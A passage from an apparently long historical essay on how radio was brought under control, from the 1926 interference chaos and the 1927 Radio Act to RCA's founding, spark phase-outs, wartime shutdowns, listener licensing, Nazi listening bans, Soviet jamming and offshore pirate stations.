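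In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge Wilkerson ruled for the company. Congress had written its own list of regulations into the Act and had given the secretary no power to add to them, so Zenith committed no crime by broadcasting outside the hours Hoover had chosen. Wilkerson also asked what rule Congress had set to guide Hoover in dividing time between Zenith and General Electric. If there was none, reading the Act to let Hoover assign hours might give him arbitrary power, and judges should avoid readings that make a statute unconstitutional.

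Wilkerson's ruling in the Zenith case was narrower than its reputation suggests. He noted that Zenith's broadcasts fell under one of Congress's own regulations, the 200-meter limit on private stations, for which the penalty was $100. A station could lose its license for repeated violations, but under the Intercity ruling Zenith could presumably have demanded a new one. Acting Attorney General William Donovan went further on July 8, 1926, when he advised that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover had no authority over any station's frequency, power or hours. The next day Hoover stopped regulating stations and asked them to regulate themselves.

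Britain's 1904 law withstood the arrival of broadcasting because it let an official refuse licenses and set their terms. Parliament had foreseen broadcasting no better than Congress did in 1912, but the Post Office used its power over licenses to confine it to a single company, the BBC, in 1922. Britain's experience therefore counts against blaming the American law's failure on a lack of foresight. The British approach had a serious drawback, since one government department could decide who would speak to the whole country by radio.

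### The months without control

Few stations did as Hoover asked. The Federal Radio Commission (1927), which Congress created to restore order, described in its first annual report how stations had moved to whatever frequencies suited them and raised their power by five to ten times. Engineers wanted at least 50 kilohertz between stations in the same city, but some stations were now only 2 kilohertz apart.

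Stations this close do more than talk over each other. Each one sends out a steady wave, the carrier, which it varies to convey speech or music. A receiver that picks up two carriers, at frequencies f₁ and f₂, also produces a tone at the difference between them:

f(tone) = |f₁ − f₂|

Carriers 10 kilohertz apart produce a 10,000-hertz tone, which is so high that radios of the 1920s barely reproduced it. A station broadcasting halfway between two channels was 5 kilohertz from each and caused a piercing 5,000-hertz whistle on both. Engineers called this heterodyne interference, and Orestes Caldwell, one of the first commissioners, compared the sound to a peanut roaster.

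The counts of stations come from several sources and do not fit together perfectly.

| Date | Broadcasting stations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 1925 | Almost 600, with 175 applications waiting | U.S. Supreme Court |
| July 1926 to February 1927 | Almost 200 new stations | U.S. Supreme Court |
| Same months | 250 new stations | Caldwell, in the commission's first report |
| Spring 1927 | 732 | Commission's first report |
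| July 1, 1927 | 698 | Commission's second report |
| June 30, 1928 | About 696 | Sum of the second report's figures for five zones |

Adding 200 new stations to 600 gives more than 732, so either some stations closed in between or one of the counts is wrong. The second report counts only stations "in licensed operation," which may explain part of the drop from 732 to 698.

When the new law took effect, 129 stations, fewer than a fifth of the total, were transmitting between the regular channels, and 41 were on or too near the channels left to Canada. Most stations still used regular channels, although some had switched to a different one. But each of the 129 spoiled reception on its own frequency and on the channels on either side, so together they were enough to ruin much of the band.

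### What the 1927 Act added

President Coolidge signed the Radio Act on February 23, 1927. It created a five-member commission, with each member from a different zone of the country, and gave it powers that Hoover had lacked. The commission could refuse an application, which the Intercity ruling had forbidden Hoover to do, and could set each station's frequency, power and hours. Congress answered Wilkerson's question about standards by telling the commission to decide according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity." Licenses expired after a limited time and gave their holders no ownership of a frequency. The maximum penalty rose to a $5,000 fine and five years in prison, enforceable from April 24.

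The commission started with the easiest problems. Its first permits, in April, moved the 129 stations back to regular channels and took the 41 off the Canadian ones. In June it reassigned almost every station in the country, leaving at least 50 kilohertz between stations in the same area. But it had 732 stations and 89 channels, more than eight stations for each channel. The commission said it could not end interference without closing at least 400 stations, and the Act gave it no power to buy stations out.

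In its second report, the Federal Radio Commission (1928) wrote that the June plan had helped in the big cities but that heterodyne whistles were still ruining reception in the countryside. As the formula above shows, this could happen even when every station obeyed the rules, because the commission allowed stations to drift up to half a kilohertz from their assigned frequency. Two stations on the same channel could therefore be a full kilohertz apart and produce a 1,000-hertz whistle, in the middle of the range of speech and music. A station's carrier can also cause a whistle much farther away than listeners can follow its program.

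Congress then made the commission's task harder with an amendment in March 1928 that required it to divide licenses, frequencies, broadcasting hours and power equally among the five zones. The northeastern zone had 27 million people, while the westernmost had 11 million in an area almost 14 times as large. The commission pointed out that the same number of stations serves a small zone much better than a large one, but it had to comply.

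In May 1928 the Federal Radio Commission issued General Order 32, which told 164 stations to show that keeping them on the air would serve the public. After hearings in July, 62 lost their licenses: 32 had made no case, 4 gave up voluntarily, and the commission ruled against the other 26 on the evidence. Another 12 had to reduce their power substantially, and 81 came through unharmed. The order worked partly because the stations had to prove that they served the public. If the commission had had to prove that they didn't, the 32 that made no case might have stayed on the air. Radio Broadcast, a magazine for enthusiasts, called the order the commission's first drastic measure and accused most of the commissioners of lacking ability and courage.

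Deleting 62 stations left the commission far short of 400. General Order 40, issued in August 1928, dealt with the rest by sorting stations into classes. A group of engineers had suggested giving 50 channels to one station each, sharing 36 among regional stations at an average of two and a half per channel, and leaving 4 for low-power local stations. Excluding the local stations, this would have let 140 stations (50 + 36 × 2.5) operate at once, out of about 700. The commission chose a milder plan that reserved 40 channels, eight in each zone, for one high-powered station each, which people could hear at night across much of the country. It assigned the other 50 channels to regional and local stations, many of which had to take turns on a shared channel.

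The new assignments took effect on November 11, 1928, more than 20 months after Congress passed the Act. The BDR's *The Great Frequency Move of 1928* reports that people at the time considered the change very successful and that most of the lawsuits against it failed.

### The Washington conference of 1927

Radio signals crossed borders, so domestic licenses could solve only part of the problem. In 1920 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan met in Washington and drafted a plan for a single international body to regulate cables and radio, but the plan failed. An opinion article in CircleID blames the Harding administration, which took office the next year. Delegates from about 80 countries met in Washington in the autumn of 1927 and had more success, partly because they built on the 1920 drafts.

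Before the 1927 conference, according to John, countries had divided frequencies by political jurisdiction, and each government decided how to use its own portion. The conference divided them by service. It assigned one band to broadcasting, for example, and others to ships or to telegraphy between fixed points, and each band was to have much the same use everywhere. The broadcasting band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilohertz, which matched American practice, except that ships could use 1,365 kilohertz. Amateurs won international recognition but kept only a few parts of the short waves, which they had once had largely to themselves.

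Allocating frequencies by service suited radio's reach better than allocating them by territory. A ship could cross the Atlantic without changing frequencies, and a government that put broadcasters on the ships' frequencies would endanger its own ships as well as other countries'. According to John, the change also shifted the advantage from the government ministries that ran telegraphs in Europe and Japan to whoever had the most advanced technology, which in the United States meant corporations.

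Countries still had to agree on who could use which channels within a band. Canada protested in 1928 that its six exclusive channels and eleven shared ones were too few. The commission replied that the division reflected the two countries' populations. The arrangement reserved no channels for Mexico, and stations just inside Mexico later caused trouble for American regulators.

### Why stations obeyed

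Licensing held because the 1927 Act made it dangerous for any station to break rules that broadcasters had good reason to want for their competitors. The usual explanation is that interference hurt broadcasters themselves, but it had hurt them just as much in the summer of 1926, when they ignored Hoover's plea. A station that moved to a quieter frequency gained at once, while the stations and listeners already there suffered much of the interference, so broadcasters had much less reason to hold back on their own.

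Licensees also did much of the policing, because each license gave its holder something to defend. When a station asked for a better frequency, the commission notified every station already on it. The commission held 51 hearings on such requests between July 1927 and March 1928, and in the great majority at least one of the notified stations appeared to object. The commission also told listeners that anyone who wanted more for a favorite station would have to name another station that should have less.

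In the first of these disputes, Zenith's station WJAZ at Mount Prospect, Illinois, asked in May 1927 to move from 1,140 to 770 kilohertz, and the commission refused. In December 1928 the commission divided short-wave frequencies among telegraph companies. It gave 40 to one firm and 21 to a subsidiary of RCA, but none to another old opponent, the Intercity Radio Telegraph Company, which had to appeal (D.C. Circuit 1931). Under the 1912 Act a company could demand a license, but now it had to persuade the commission that the public would benefit.

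Listeners, who had bought radios and could hardly hear anything on them, supported the commission from the start. An official spent several weeks reading 3,000 of their letters and telegrams and found broad agreement that pirate stations deserved no consideration. Many correspondents wanted the government to make stations install crystals or other devices to hold them to their frequencies. Some of the later mail was less spontaneous, because broadcasters enlisted their audiences to lobby for better assignments.

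A broadcaster could not easily hide, either, because it needed an audience and so had to use the same frequency at regular hours and announce who it was. Inspectors could locate even a station that concealed its name. A loop antenna receives a signal most weakly when its flat side faces the transmitter, so an inspector can turn the loop until the signal fades and read off the direction. Readings from two different places give two lines on a map that cross at the transmitter. This works best against stations that stay put and transmit for hours. As far as anyone knows, the unidentified amateur behind the call sign 1AAW did neither. The commission could not keep the 13 portable broadcasting stations a safe distance from other stations as they traveled, so it ordered them all off the air in July 1928.

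All this let a small agency control a large industry. The commission spent $92,545 in the year to June 1928. It had no legal department until that month and no engineering division until August, and by the end of September it employed 57 people. These figures understate the effort, because the Commerce Department's radio supervisors did much of the monitoring. Even with their help, 57 people could not have forced 700 unwilling stations to comply.

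The courts also backed the commission. In 1933, in a case involving stations in Illinois and Indiana, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the commission could change its allocations when a fair distribution required it. A license holder could therefore lose a frequency to a station in another state without breaking any rule.

### Who paid for order

The commission had to choose which stations could broadcast, as well as keep their signals apart, and it knew that this restricted speech. In April 1927 Henry Bellows, one of its members, told the League of Women Voters that the Act prohibited censorship but that the physics of radio compelled "a censorship of the most extraordinary kind." Anyone could start another newspaper, but the commission would have to turn away several hundred applicants for lack of room. He thought this would last until a new discovery let many more stations broadcast at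 once.

According to MTSU's *Radio Act of 1927*, broadcasters had also feared that licensing might turn into censorship, so the Act denied the commission power over program content, apart from a ban on obscene, indecent or profane language. The Act also required a station that gave time to one political candidate to offer equal opportunities to the others.

These safeguards did not protect everyone. *Making the Fairness Doctrine Great Again* (Hazlett, 2018) describes the 1929 license renewals of two stations, the Chicago Federation of Labor's WCFL and the Socialist Party's WEVD. The commission warned against "propaganda stations," its term for stations that existed to spread their owners' opinions, and restricted the two stations' power and hours. Hazlett says both then adopted more conventional programs to avoid financial ruin. He is a longtime critic of broadcast regulation and was writing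 in a libertarian magazine, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. Throughout 1927 and 1928 the commission issued licenses for a few months at most, so a station always had a renewal coming up and a reason to avoid offense, even if nobody told it what to say.

The legal defense of this system is the scarcity argument, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *NBC v. United States*. The case concerned rules that the FCC, the commission's successor, had made in 1941 to loosen the radio networks' hold on local stations. The networks said that the FCC could act only as a kind of traffic officer, keeping signals apart, and that the rules violated their freedom of speech. Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion runs as follows:

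1. Nature limits the number of stations that can operate without interfering with one another.
2. More people want to broadcast than the spectrum can accommodate, so the government must turn some of them away.
3. Turning someone away is therefore not in itself a denial of free speech.
4. Engineering cannot decide between two applicants who are equally qualified, so the government must also compare the service they would give the public.
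5. It may therefore refuse licenses to stations whose contracts with networks would make that service worse.

Frankfurter added a limit. If the government chose among applicants by their political, economic or social views, the case would be "wholly different."

The fourth step is the weakest. Scarcity means that broadcasters must be chosen somehow, but a lottery or an auction could choose them without requiring officials to judge programs. The argument also fits awkwardly with the law on newspapers. As Hazlett points out, the Court in 1974 unanimously struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. It accepted that the newspaper might have a local monopoly but still held that the government could not tell its editors what to publish.

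Licensing also favored stations that were already strong. The commission compared applicants' past service and their resources for producing programs, and a newcomer had little of either. Some historians suspect that General Order 40 forced out nonprofit stations, which could not afford the equipment needed to meet its technical standards, but the question is unsettled. By the early 1940s, NBC held licenses for 10 stations and CBS for 8. The FCC found that these were among the most powerful and desirable stations in the country and that rival networks could never get access to them. The government had granted those licenses itself, and it then needed more rules to limit the resulting concentration.

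### Would property rights have worked?

In a 1959 article on the FCC, the economist Ronald Coase disputed the argument that the government must allocate radio frequencies because they are scarce. Land, labor and steel are scarce too, he wrote, and nobody thinks a federal commission must hand them out. There would also be chaos in real estate if anyone could build on any piece of land. He attributed the trouble in 1926 to a lack of property rights in frequencies. If the law had let people own the right to transmit on a given frequency, they could have bought and sold that right, and courts could have dealt with trespassers. Frequencies would then have gone to whoever valued them most, and officials would not have had to weigh the merits of different programs, such as jazz orchestras and religious services.

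Something like this had begun to happen in November 1926, when a Chicago judge considered a complaint from the owner of WGN, an established station, against a newer station that had moved too close to its frequency. He ruled that WGN had acquired a right by using the frequency first, and he ordered the newer station to stay farther from it. Three weeks later, Congress passed a resolution that required licensees to waive all claims to own a wavelength. Hazlett has argued in other work that this timing was no coincidence. In his view, politicians and large broadcasters abandoned a workable system of first-come rights because licensing gave the politicians influence and protected the broadcasters from competition.

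David Moss and Michael Fein replied in 2003 that Coase had misunderstood what Congress was trying to do. They argued from the record of the debates that legislators knew about private ownership of frequencies and rejected it, mainly because they feared that a few companies would gain control over public opinion, which worried them more than interference did. The Supreme Court had offered a similar explanation in 1940, when it wrote that Congress acted out of a widespread fear of monopoly in broadcasting. This is a good answer to the claim that Congress overlooked private ownership, but a weaker defense of the results of licensing, given how much NBC and CBS came to control under it.

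Private ownership of the airwaves would have been hard to define in 1927, because nobody could map where a radio signal ended. The Federal Radio Commission complained that stations carried unaccountably far in some directions and hardly at all in others, and that only experience, "not engineering theory," could show which of them would interfere. At night, when the ionosphere returned signals to the ground hundreds of miles away, a station in Illinois might have had to sue dozens of others in as many courts. The commission couldn't predict interference either, but it could revise its assignments every 60 or 90 days as complaints came in. Ownership would have made early mistakes harder to undo, although owners could have corrected some of them by trading.

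A federal commission and private ownership were not the only possibilities. Rosen recounts in *The Modern Stentors* (1980) that the Navy's communications service wanted to ban broadcasting as a frivolous use of the airwaves. Towns also passed their own rules. In 1923 Atchison, Kansas, banned unnecessary electrical disturbance of the atmosphere within the city limits, aiming at spark transmitters and badly shielded equipment. Kirkpatrick argues that state or local boards could have governed weak stations, much as state commissions shared control of the telephone, but that lawyers and judges ruled this out by declaring all radio to be interstate commerce. His argument is reasonable for a small station heard only in its own town, but much weaker for the high-powered stations whose whistles were spoiling reception several states away.

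The events of 1926 cannot show whether Coase or Congress was right. During those months the United States had neither effective licensing nor settled property rights, so the chaos is evidence against having no enforceable rule. One ruling from a local judge is too little to show how ownership would have worked across 700 stations. The FCC put Coase's idea to use in 1994, when it began auctioning licenses, chiefly for mobile services. Companies have since paid many billions of dollars for them. Under the Communications Act, however, a license still conveys the use of a channel, not its ownership.

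## What happened when states tried to control equipment, listeners and foreign stations?

The 1927 licensing system worked on broadcasters that wanted a secure place on the air and could lose it. Governments also tried to control radio equipment, people who only listened, and stations outside their borders. The people and companies targeted by these controls had less to gain from obeying, and the results ranged from lasting success to expensive failure.

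### The alternator and the founding of RCA

In 1919 the best long-distance transmitter was a machine that Ernst Alexanderson had developed at General Electric. It worked like the generator in a power station, only much faster. A slotted steel rotor spun past a ring of magnetic poles and produced an alternating current with a frequency of

f = p × n

where p is the number of pairs of poles and n is the number of revolutions per second. With 600 pairs and 36 revolutions a second, the frequency is 21,600 hertz, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 13,900 meters.

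The British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of the machine. It offered $3,048,000 for 24 complete transmitters, plus $1 million toward development costs (Howeth, 1963, *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*). The offer alarmed US naval officers because Britain already dominated the ocean cables. On April 7 and 8, 1919, Rear Admiral William Bullard and his colleague Stanford Hooper met General Electric's directors in New York and appealed to their patriotism. The directors voted to break off the talks with Marconi, although General Electric had spent more than $1 million on the machine and now had no ready buyer for it.

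Bullard told the company that President Wilson wanted radio kept in American hands. No written instruction from Wilson survives, and nobody investigated Wilson's role until 1929, when both he and Bullard were dead. Howeth, a retired navy captain, infers Wilson's involvement from the circumstances.

The officers then suggested that General Electric start its own radio company. They helped draft an agreement under which the Navy would urge Congress to grant the new company a monopoly, but the secretary of the Navy would not sign it without consulting others. General Electric went ahead anyway and bought out the British shareholders of Marconi's American subsidiary, who sold partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign control of American stations. In October 1919 it incorporated the Radio Corporation of America, or RCA. Only US citizens could be directors, and foreigners could hold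 and vote no more than 20 percent of the stock.

The Navy had gotten what it wanted in about six months, without a statute or a formal order. This was possible because only one company made the alternator, and that company cared about its relations with the government. The Navy wanted to prevent a British monopoly, and it kept the alternator from the British only briefly. RCA soon agreed to exchange messages with British Marconi, and Marconi's big station in Wales began using Alexanderson transmitters on April 24, 1921, according to *Marconi's Carnarvon Station 1912-1939* (Rowlands, 2022). By the end of August, the station was testing a transmitter with 30 vacuum tubes, which went into regular service in 1922.

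Tubes could also generate short waves, which the alternator could not. To reach a wavelength of 100 meters, the machine in the example above would have needed to spin 5,000 times a second. Aitken (1985), in *The Continuous Wave*, estimates that by the early 1920s an amateur with short waves and a good receiver could do with 1 kilowatt what the big companies had been using 200 kilowatts to do.

RCA planned ten alternators for Radio Central, its showpiece station on Long Island, but installed only two. *The World's Greatest Radio Station* (Taussig, 1922), a visitor's description, mentions that the engineers at its receiving site spent their spare time running an amateur station whose signals had been among the first to cross the Atlantic in the amateur tests. One of those engineers, Harold Beverage, later recalled a 1926 test at Radio Central in which listeners in South America heard a small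 short-wave transmitter with a 25-foot antenna more easily than the 200-kilowatt alternator.

General Electric built only 20 of the 200-kilowatt alternators. Two went to Brazil in 1924 and came back in 1926 without entering service. White notes in *Alternator-Transmitter Development (1891-1922)* that construction stopped abruptly, though some machines ran through the 1940s and the US Navy used several in the Second World War to reach distant ships. They still worked, but owning them no longer gave control over world communications. Export controls on AI chips, like control of the alternators, depend on the controlled machine staying ahead of its substitutes.

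### Vacuum tubes as a chokepoint

Patents gave RCA a second and apparently stronger hold on equipment. By 1921, RCA and its partners controlled nearly every important American patent on continuous-wave radio. Any receiver better than a crystal set needed at least one vacuum tube, and RCA claimed to be the only legal supplier, except for sales to amateurs. This made the tube a chokepoint, a step that many users depend on and few suppliers control.

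RCA's patents failed almost at once to keep other companies out of the receiver market. By the end of 1922 about 200 independent companies were making receivers, according to Aitken. Americans spent $60 million on receivers that year, and only $11 million of it went to RCA. Some of these companies thought their circuits avoided RCA's patents, and others knew they were infringing and expected to get away with it. RCA dropped distributors who ordered only tubes, since most of those tubes ended up in competitors' sets. But the inventor Lee de Forest had kept the right to sell tubes to amateurs, and he interpreted "amateur" broadly. RCA sued to make his customers promise not to use the tubes commercially, and lost.

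RCA's position also became a political liability. Few people had objected while it was competing with foreign companies for overseas telegrams, but once it was selling to families, critics called it "the radio trust." The Federal Trade Commission investigated in 1922 and 1923, and the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit in 1930. RCA risked losing its licenses, because the 1927 Act barred the radio commission from licensing any company that a court had finally found guilty of monopolizing radio communication. It had already come close to losing them in another case, when two of the five commissioners voted against it. RCA settled in 1932. Two of its owners, General Electric and Westinghouse, agreed to give up their shares, and the companies had to open their patent agreements to others.

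RCA did much better at keeping competitors out of international telegraphy. A company that wanted to send messages to Europe needed a station there to receive them, and RCA had exclusive agreements with the main foreign operators. Westinghouse had patents and money in 1920 but could not enter the market. A household needed no such partner to use a receiver and could buy tubes from anyone willing to sell them.

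### The end of spark transmitters

Governments had more success in phasing out spark transmitters. Each cycle in a spark's burst of waves is weaker than the last by a factor of e^(−δ), where δ (delta) measures how fast the burst fades. The faster it fades, the more frequencies it covers. At half power, the width of the signal is

Δf = δ × f / π

The American law of 1912 allowed δ to be as high as 0.2. A ship transmitting at 500 kilohertz could therefore legally spread its signal over about 32 kilohertz, more than three broadcasting channels, and weaker parts of the signal covered an even wider band. In January 1928 a New Zealand press report, *Ship Interference*, complained that listeners could not tune out ships' spark sets, especially when trying to hear distant stations.

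The Washington conference of 1927 set a timetable, printed in *General Regulations annexed to the International Radiotelegraph Convention* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1928).

| Date | What the regulations ended |
|---|---|
| From the start | New spark transmitters at land stations |
| January 1, 1930 | Spark below 375 kilohertz, except at existing land stations; new sets of 300 watts or more on ships and aircraft |
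| January 1, 1935 | All spark transmitters at land stations |
| January 1, 1940 | All other spark transmitters of 300 watts or more |

Britain had started converting its coast stations by June 1928, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1928). Today's Radio Regulations still forbid this type of wave.

The timetable for phasing out spark transmitters was easy to keep. Tube transmitters reached farther on less power, so owners had reason to switch anyway. A shipowner who installed a spark set in 1929 could use it for ten years, about long enough to wear it out. Anyone within range could hear a violation. The regulations also let stations choose their equipment as long as their signals met the rules, so regulators did not have to keep up with every new design. The timetable sped up a change that was already happening, so it is weaker evidence that governments could have forced owners to give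 up a transmitter they still preferred.

### Closing amateur stations in wartime

On April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson signed the White House's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), which provided for the government to take over the radio stations it needed and close the rest. The instructions to amateurs, reprinted in QST's *War!* (1917), required them to lower their antennas to the ground, disconnect their equipment, including receivers, and return a form confirming that they had done so. Anyone who failed to return the form could expect an investigation. According to *Shut Down and Called Up*, sheriff's deputies and police in Buffalo, New York, had closed more than 300 stations by mid-April, and the city set up a listening post to find any that remained.

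*Guarding the Ether During the War* (Boucheron, 1919) describes how the Navy found stations that kept transmitting. Operators at listening stations covered wavelengths from 50 to 50,000 meters. When one heard a suspicious signal, three direction-finding stations took bearings that placed the transmitter to within about a mile. This was roughly the best the method could do, since a one-degree error shifts a bearing line by about nine-tenths of a mile at a distance of 50 miles. Investigators then drove to the neighborhood and looked for suspicious wires, because amateurs had disguised their antennas as clotheslines, fences and chicken netting. The investigators confiscated the equipment and frightened its owners, and the Navy publicized the cases. Boucheron writes that every station outside military supervision soon closed.

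Receivers were much harder to find, because they gave investigators no signal to trace. Two young engineers in the Bronx ran fine enameled wire under the cornices of two apartment houses and logged stations in France, Germany and Italy. They might never have been caught if an electrician repairing the building's bells had not leaned over the roof's edge and felt the wire. Boucheron doesn't say how many receivers went undetected, and nobody could have known.

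While the United States was still neutral, people all over the country reported secret stations that were supposedly helping one side or the other. Naval investigators did not confirm a single one, according to *Operations and Organization of United States Naval Radio Service During Neutrality Period* (Howeth, 1963). The only open defiance came from a well-known company, American Marconi. In September 1914 its station at Siasconset, Massachusetts, forwarded a British cruiser's request for supplies without showing it to the naval censor, and the company denied that the Navy had any right of censorship. The Navy stopped the station from transmitting for almost four months, and the company's lawsuit failed.

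Amateurs did not get back on the air until November 1919, a year after the armistice, according to ARRL's *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I*. Most had obeyed the shutdown order without much policing. The ARRL had offered to help find illegal stations even before the order, and many of its members joined the Navy as operators.

The government closed amateur stations again on December 8, 1941, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and began reopening their frequencies in late 1945. This time it did not forbid listening. More than four in five American homes had a radio by then, and the government wanted people to hear the news. Direction finding had also improved. Within days of Pearl Harbor, American monitors traced an unidentified signal to the German embassy in Washington. In Brussels that month, German direction finders located a house from which a Soviet spy ring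 had been transmitting for hours a night. Spies who survived learned to send short messages, change frequencies and move.

### Unlicensed listeners in Britain

Britain tried to control listeners in peacetime, mainly to raise money. From November 1922 a household needed a license costing ten shillings a year to receive the BBC, which got half of the fee. The set had to be British and made by one of the manufacturers that owned the BBC, and the BBC also collected a royalty on it. People who built their own sets could apply for an experimenter's license, but the Post Office was reluctant to issue one to somebody who only wanted to avoid buying an approved set.

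Many people did want that. Parts were cheap, and a simple receiver took an evening to build. At the end of 1922 there were only about 36,000 licenses. By the following spring, the Post Office had tens of thousands of applications from people who claimed to be experimenters, and it did not know how to handle them. Many others were listening without a license, and nobody could count them. Some revealed themselves by accident, because a receiver with its amplification turned up too far made the neighbors' sets howl, but a well-adjusted receiver gave no sign that it was in use.

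A government committee looked into the problem in 1923, and that autumn the Post Office changed the rules instead of hunting for offenders. It introduced a license for people who built their own sets and another that let owners of unlicensed sets become legal, without asking where the parts had come from. The number of licenses more than doubled within weeks, which suggests that many people had been listening illegally. It reached nearly 600,000 by the end of the year and passed two million in 1926. The Post Office soon dropped the separate categories and charged everyone ten shillings.

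The part of the system that protected manufacturers collapsed within a year, while the fee lasted until 1971 for radio and still exists for television. People would pay a modest amount for programs they enjoyed, but not several pounds for an approved set when they could build one for much less. Evasion never disappeared, but the BBC did not need every listener to pay. A government trying to stop people from listening at all could not tolerate that much evasion.

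### Germany's ban on foreign broadcasts

On September 1, 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, a German decree made it a crime to listen deliberately to foreign stations, punishable by imprisonment with hard labor or, in minor cases, ordinary prison. Anyone who spread foreign news that might weaken the country's resistance could face the death penalty. The authorities also distributed cards to hang on radio dials, warning that listening to foreign stations was a crime against national security.

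The police could not detect an ordinary receiver from the street, so they depended on neighbors, colleagues and relatives to report listeners. Some informers did so to settle a private quarrel. In the early 1940s the courts convicted somewhat fewer than a thousand people a year, in a country with more than ten million licensed sets. That is less than one conviction a year for every ten thousand sets. The Gestapo arrested or warned many others, and the sentences were harsh enough to frighten people who were never convicted. Helmuth Hübener, a Hamburg teenager, listened to the BBC and wrote leaflets based on what he heard. The regime beheaded him in October 1942, when he was 17.

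Many Germans listened anyway, with the volume down or a blanket over the set. Estimates for the last years of the war run as high as 10 or 15 million BBC listeners, but they are rough because nobody could take a reliable survey. The interrogations, denunciations and repeated official warnings are better evidence that many people listened than any single figure is. The ban probably did more to stop people from discussing the broadcasts than from hearing them, because anyone they talked to could report them.

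The German government had also made foreign listening easier by promoting cheap receivers to bring its propaganda into every home. Even the cheapest could often pick up foreign stations after dark. Confiscating the sets would have stopped people from hearing the government's own broadcasts too. In occupied Norway and the Netherlands, German authorities accepted that loss and ordered most people to hand over their radios. Some people hid a set, and underground newspapers passed on the BBC's news to the rest.

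### Soviet jamming

The Soviet Union tried to make foreign programs unintelligible. It began jamming the Voice of America, the US government's station, in 1948 and the BBC the next year. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequency as the program, deliberately creating the interference that licensing was supposed to prevent.

One of the two kinds of jammer Soviet engineers used was a powerful station, hundreds or thousands of kilometers away, that bounced noise off the ionosphere. These stations covered large regions, but not reliably. After sunset the ionosphere thins, and the higher short-wave frequencies pass through it into space. In the early evening, a broadcaster in western Europe could choose a frequency that still reflected off the daylit sky to the west but passed through the darker sky above jammers farther east. Engineers called this protection from jamming "twilight immunity".

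Local jammers worked at any hour because their noise traveled along the ground, but each one covered a radius of only perhaps 20 to 30 kilometers, an area of about 1,300 to 2,800 square kilometers. Covering all 22.4 million square kilometers of the Soviet Union would have taken roughly 8,000 to 18,000 sites, each with a transmitter for every frequency being jammed, so the government concentrated on cities. The Communist Party acknowledged in an internal 1958 report that people could still hear foreign stations in most of the country outside the centers of a few large cities.

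Western estimates of the cost of jamming in the 1980s range from about $100 million to about $1 billion a year, and no published Soviet accounts exist to check them against. Surveys of Soviet citizens traveling abroad, adjusted because travelers were not typical of the population, suggested that about a quarter of adults heard Western stations in an average week. Many others must have given up listening because of the noise, or heard so little that they tried only during a crisis.

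The Soviet government also controlled receivers. Its factories generally left out the short-wave bands below 25 meters, where jamming was harder, but hobbyists learned to add them. The government never stopped making short-wave sets, because its own broadcasts used short waves to reach remote areas.

Soviet jamming rose and fell with foreign policy. The Soviet Union stopped jamming the BBC and the Voice of America in 1963, resumed when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, stopped again in 1973 and resumed in 1980 during the strikes in Poland. But it jammed Radio Liberty, a US-funded station focused on Soviet affairs, without a break from 1953 until November 1988. Jamming made listening unpleasant for 40 years and ended because Mikhail Gorbachev's government no longer wanted it.

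### Brinkley's stations on the Mexican border

The United States also had trouble with signals from abroad, though the broadcaster, John Brinkley, was American. He became rich in Kansas by implanting goat glands in men who wanted to regain their virility, and he prescribed medicines over the radio to listeners he had never examined. In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew his station's license, and Kansas revoked his medical license. The next year he opened a station at Villa Acuña, Mexico, across the Rio Grande from Del Rio, Texas. By the later 1930s its successor, XERA, had a 500-kilowatt transmitter, ten times the normal American limit, and people could hear it across much of the United States.

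Mexico had little reason to stop him. It still had no reserved broadcasting channels, and high-powered stations on the border gave it something to bargain with.

Congress therefore targeted the American studios. Brinkley had been speaking from Texas over a telephone line to the transmitter. Section 325(b) of the Communications Act of 1934 required FCC permission to run a studio in the United States that supplied programs to a foreign station regularly heard in the country. Border broadcasters responded by recording their programs on discs and taking them across the river. The government prosecuted another border broadcaster, Norman Baker, who sold a false cancer cure, but an appeals court overturned his conviction in 1937 because the law did not cover recordings carried across the border.

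A treaty had more effect. In Havana in December 1937, the countries of North America agreed on a new division of the broadcasting band, which gave Mexico six channels for powerful stations of its own. The treaty took effect in March 1941 and led Mexico to close XERA that year. By then Brinkley was already bankrupt. He had lost a libel suit against a doctor who called him a quack, and former patients had sued him. The treaty reduced interference, but other high-powered stations went on broadcasting to Americans from the Mexican side of the border for decades, including one at Villa Acuña that sold listeners goods such as baby chicks and prayer cloths.

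### Offshore stations and the 1967 Act

In the 1960s the BBC had a legal monopoly on British radio and played little pop music. Radio Caroline began broadcasting it at Easter 1964 from a ship off the coast of Essex, just outside the three-mile limit of British waters, and other stations followed. They attracted millions of listeners and sold advertising to well-known companies. British law did not apply to a foreign-registered ship on the high seas, and boarding one would have caused a diplomatic quarrel. Some stations broadcast from old wartime forts in the Thames estuary, but courts found that the forts were inside British waters and convicted several of the operators.

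The ships still depended on land for nearly all their food, fuel, records, staff and, above all, money. Denmark and Sweden had closed offshore stations in 1962 by making it illegal to assist them, and in 1965 members of the Council of Europe signed an agreement to pass similar laws. Britain's Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act, which came into force at midnight on August 14, 1967, made it a crime for anyone in Britain to supply an offshore station, carry people or goods to it, or advertise on it, and for British subjects to work on one. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

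Radio London, probably the most profitable of the stations, shut down that afternoon. Within hours only Caroline's two ships were left. Caroline moved its office to Amsterdam and got its supplies from the Netherlands, which had not yet passed such a law, but British advertisers stayed away. In March 1968 one of Caroline's Dutch suppliers towed both ships into port because Caroline owed it money.

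The Act worked because large advertisers were easy to trace and had reputations to protect, and stations could not pay their bills without them. The BBC also helped by opening a pop station, Radio 1, six weeks later and hiring many of the offshore disc jockeys, so listeners lost less than they had feared. Caroline returned in 1972 and broadcast on and off until about 1990, at times with hidden suppliers and foreign or religious sponsors. A few people willing to live on an old ship with little income could keep a station going, but the profitable industry of 1967 did not come back.

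### Who had to cooperate

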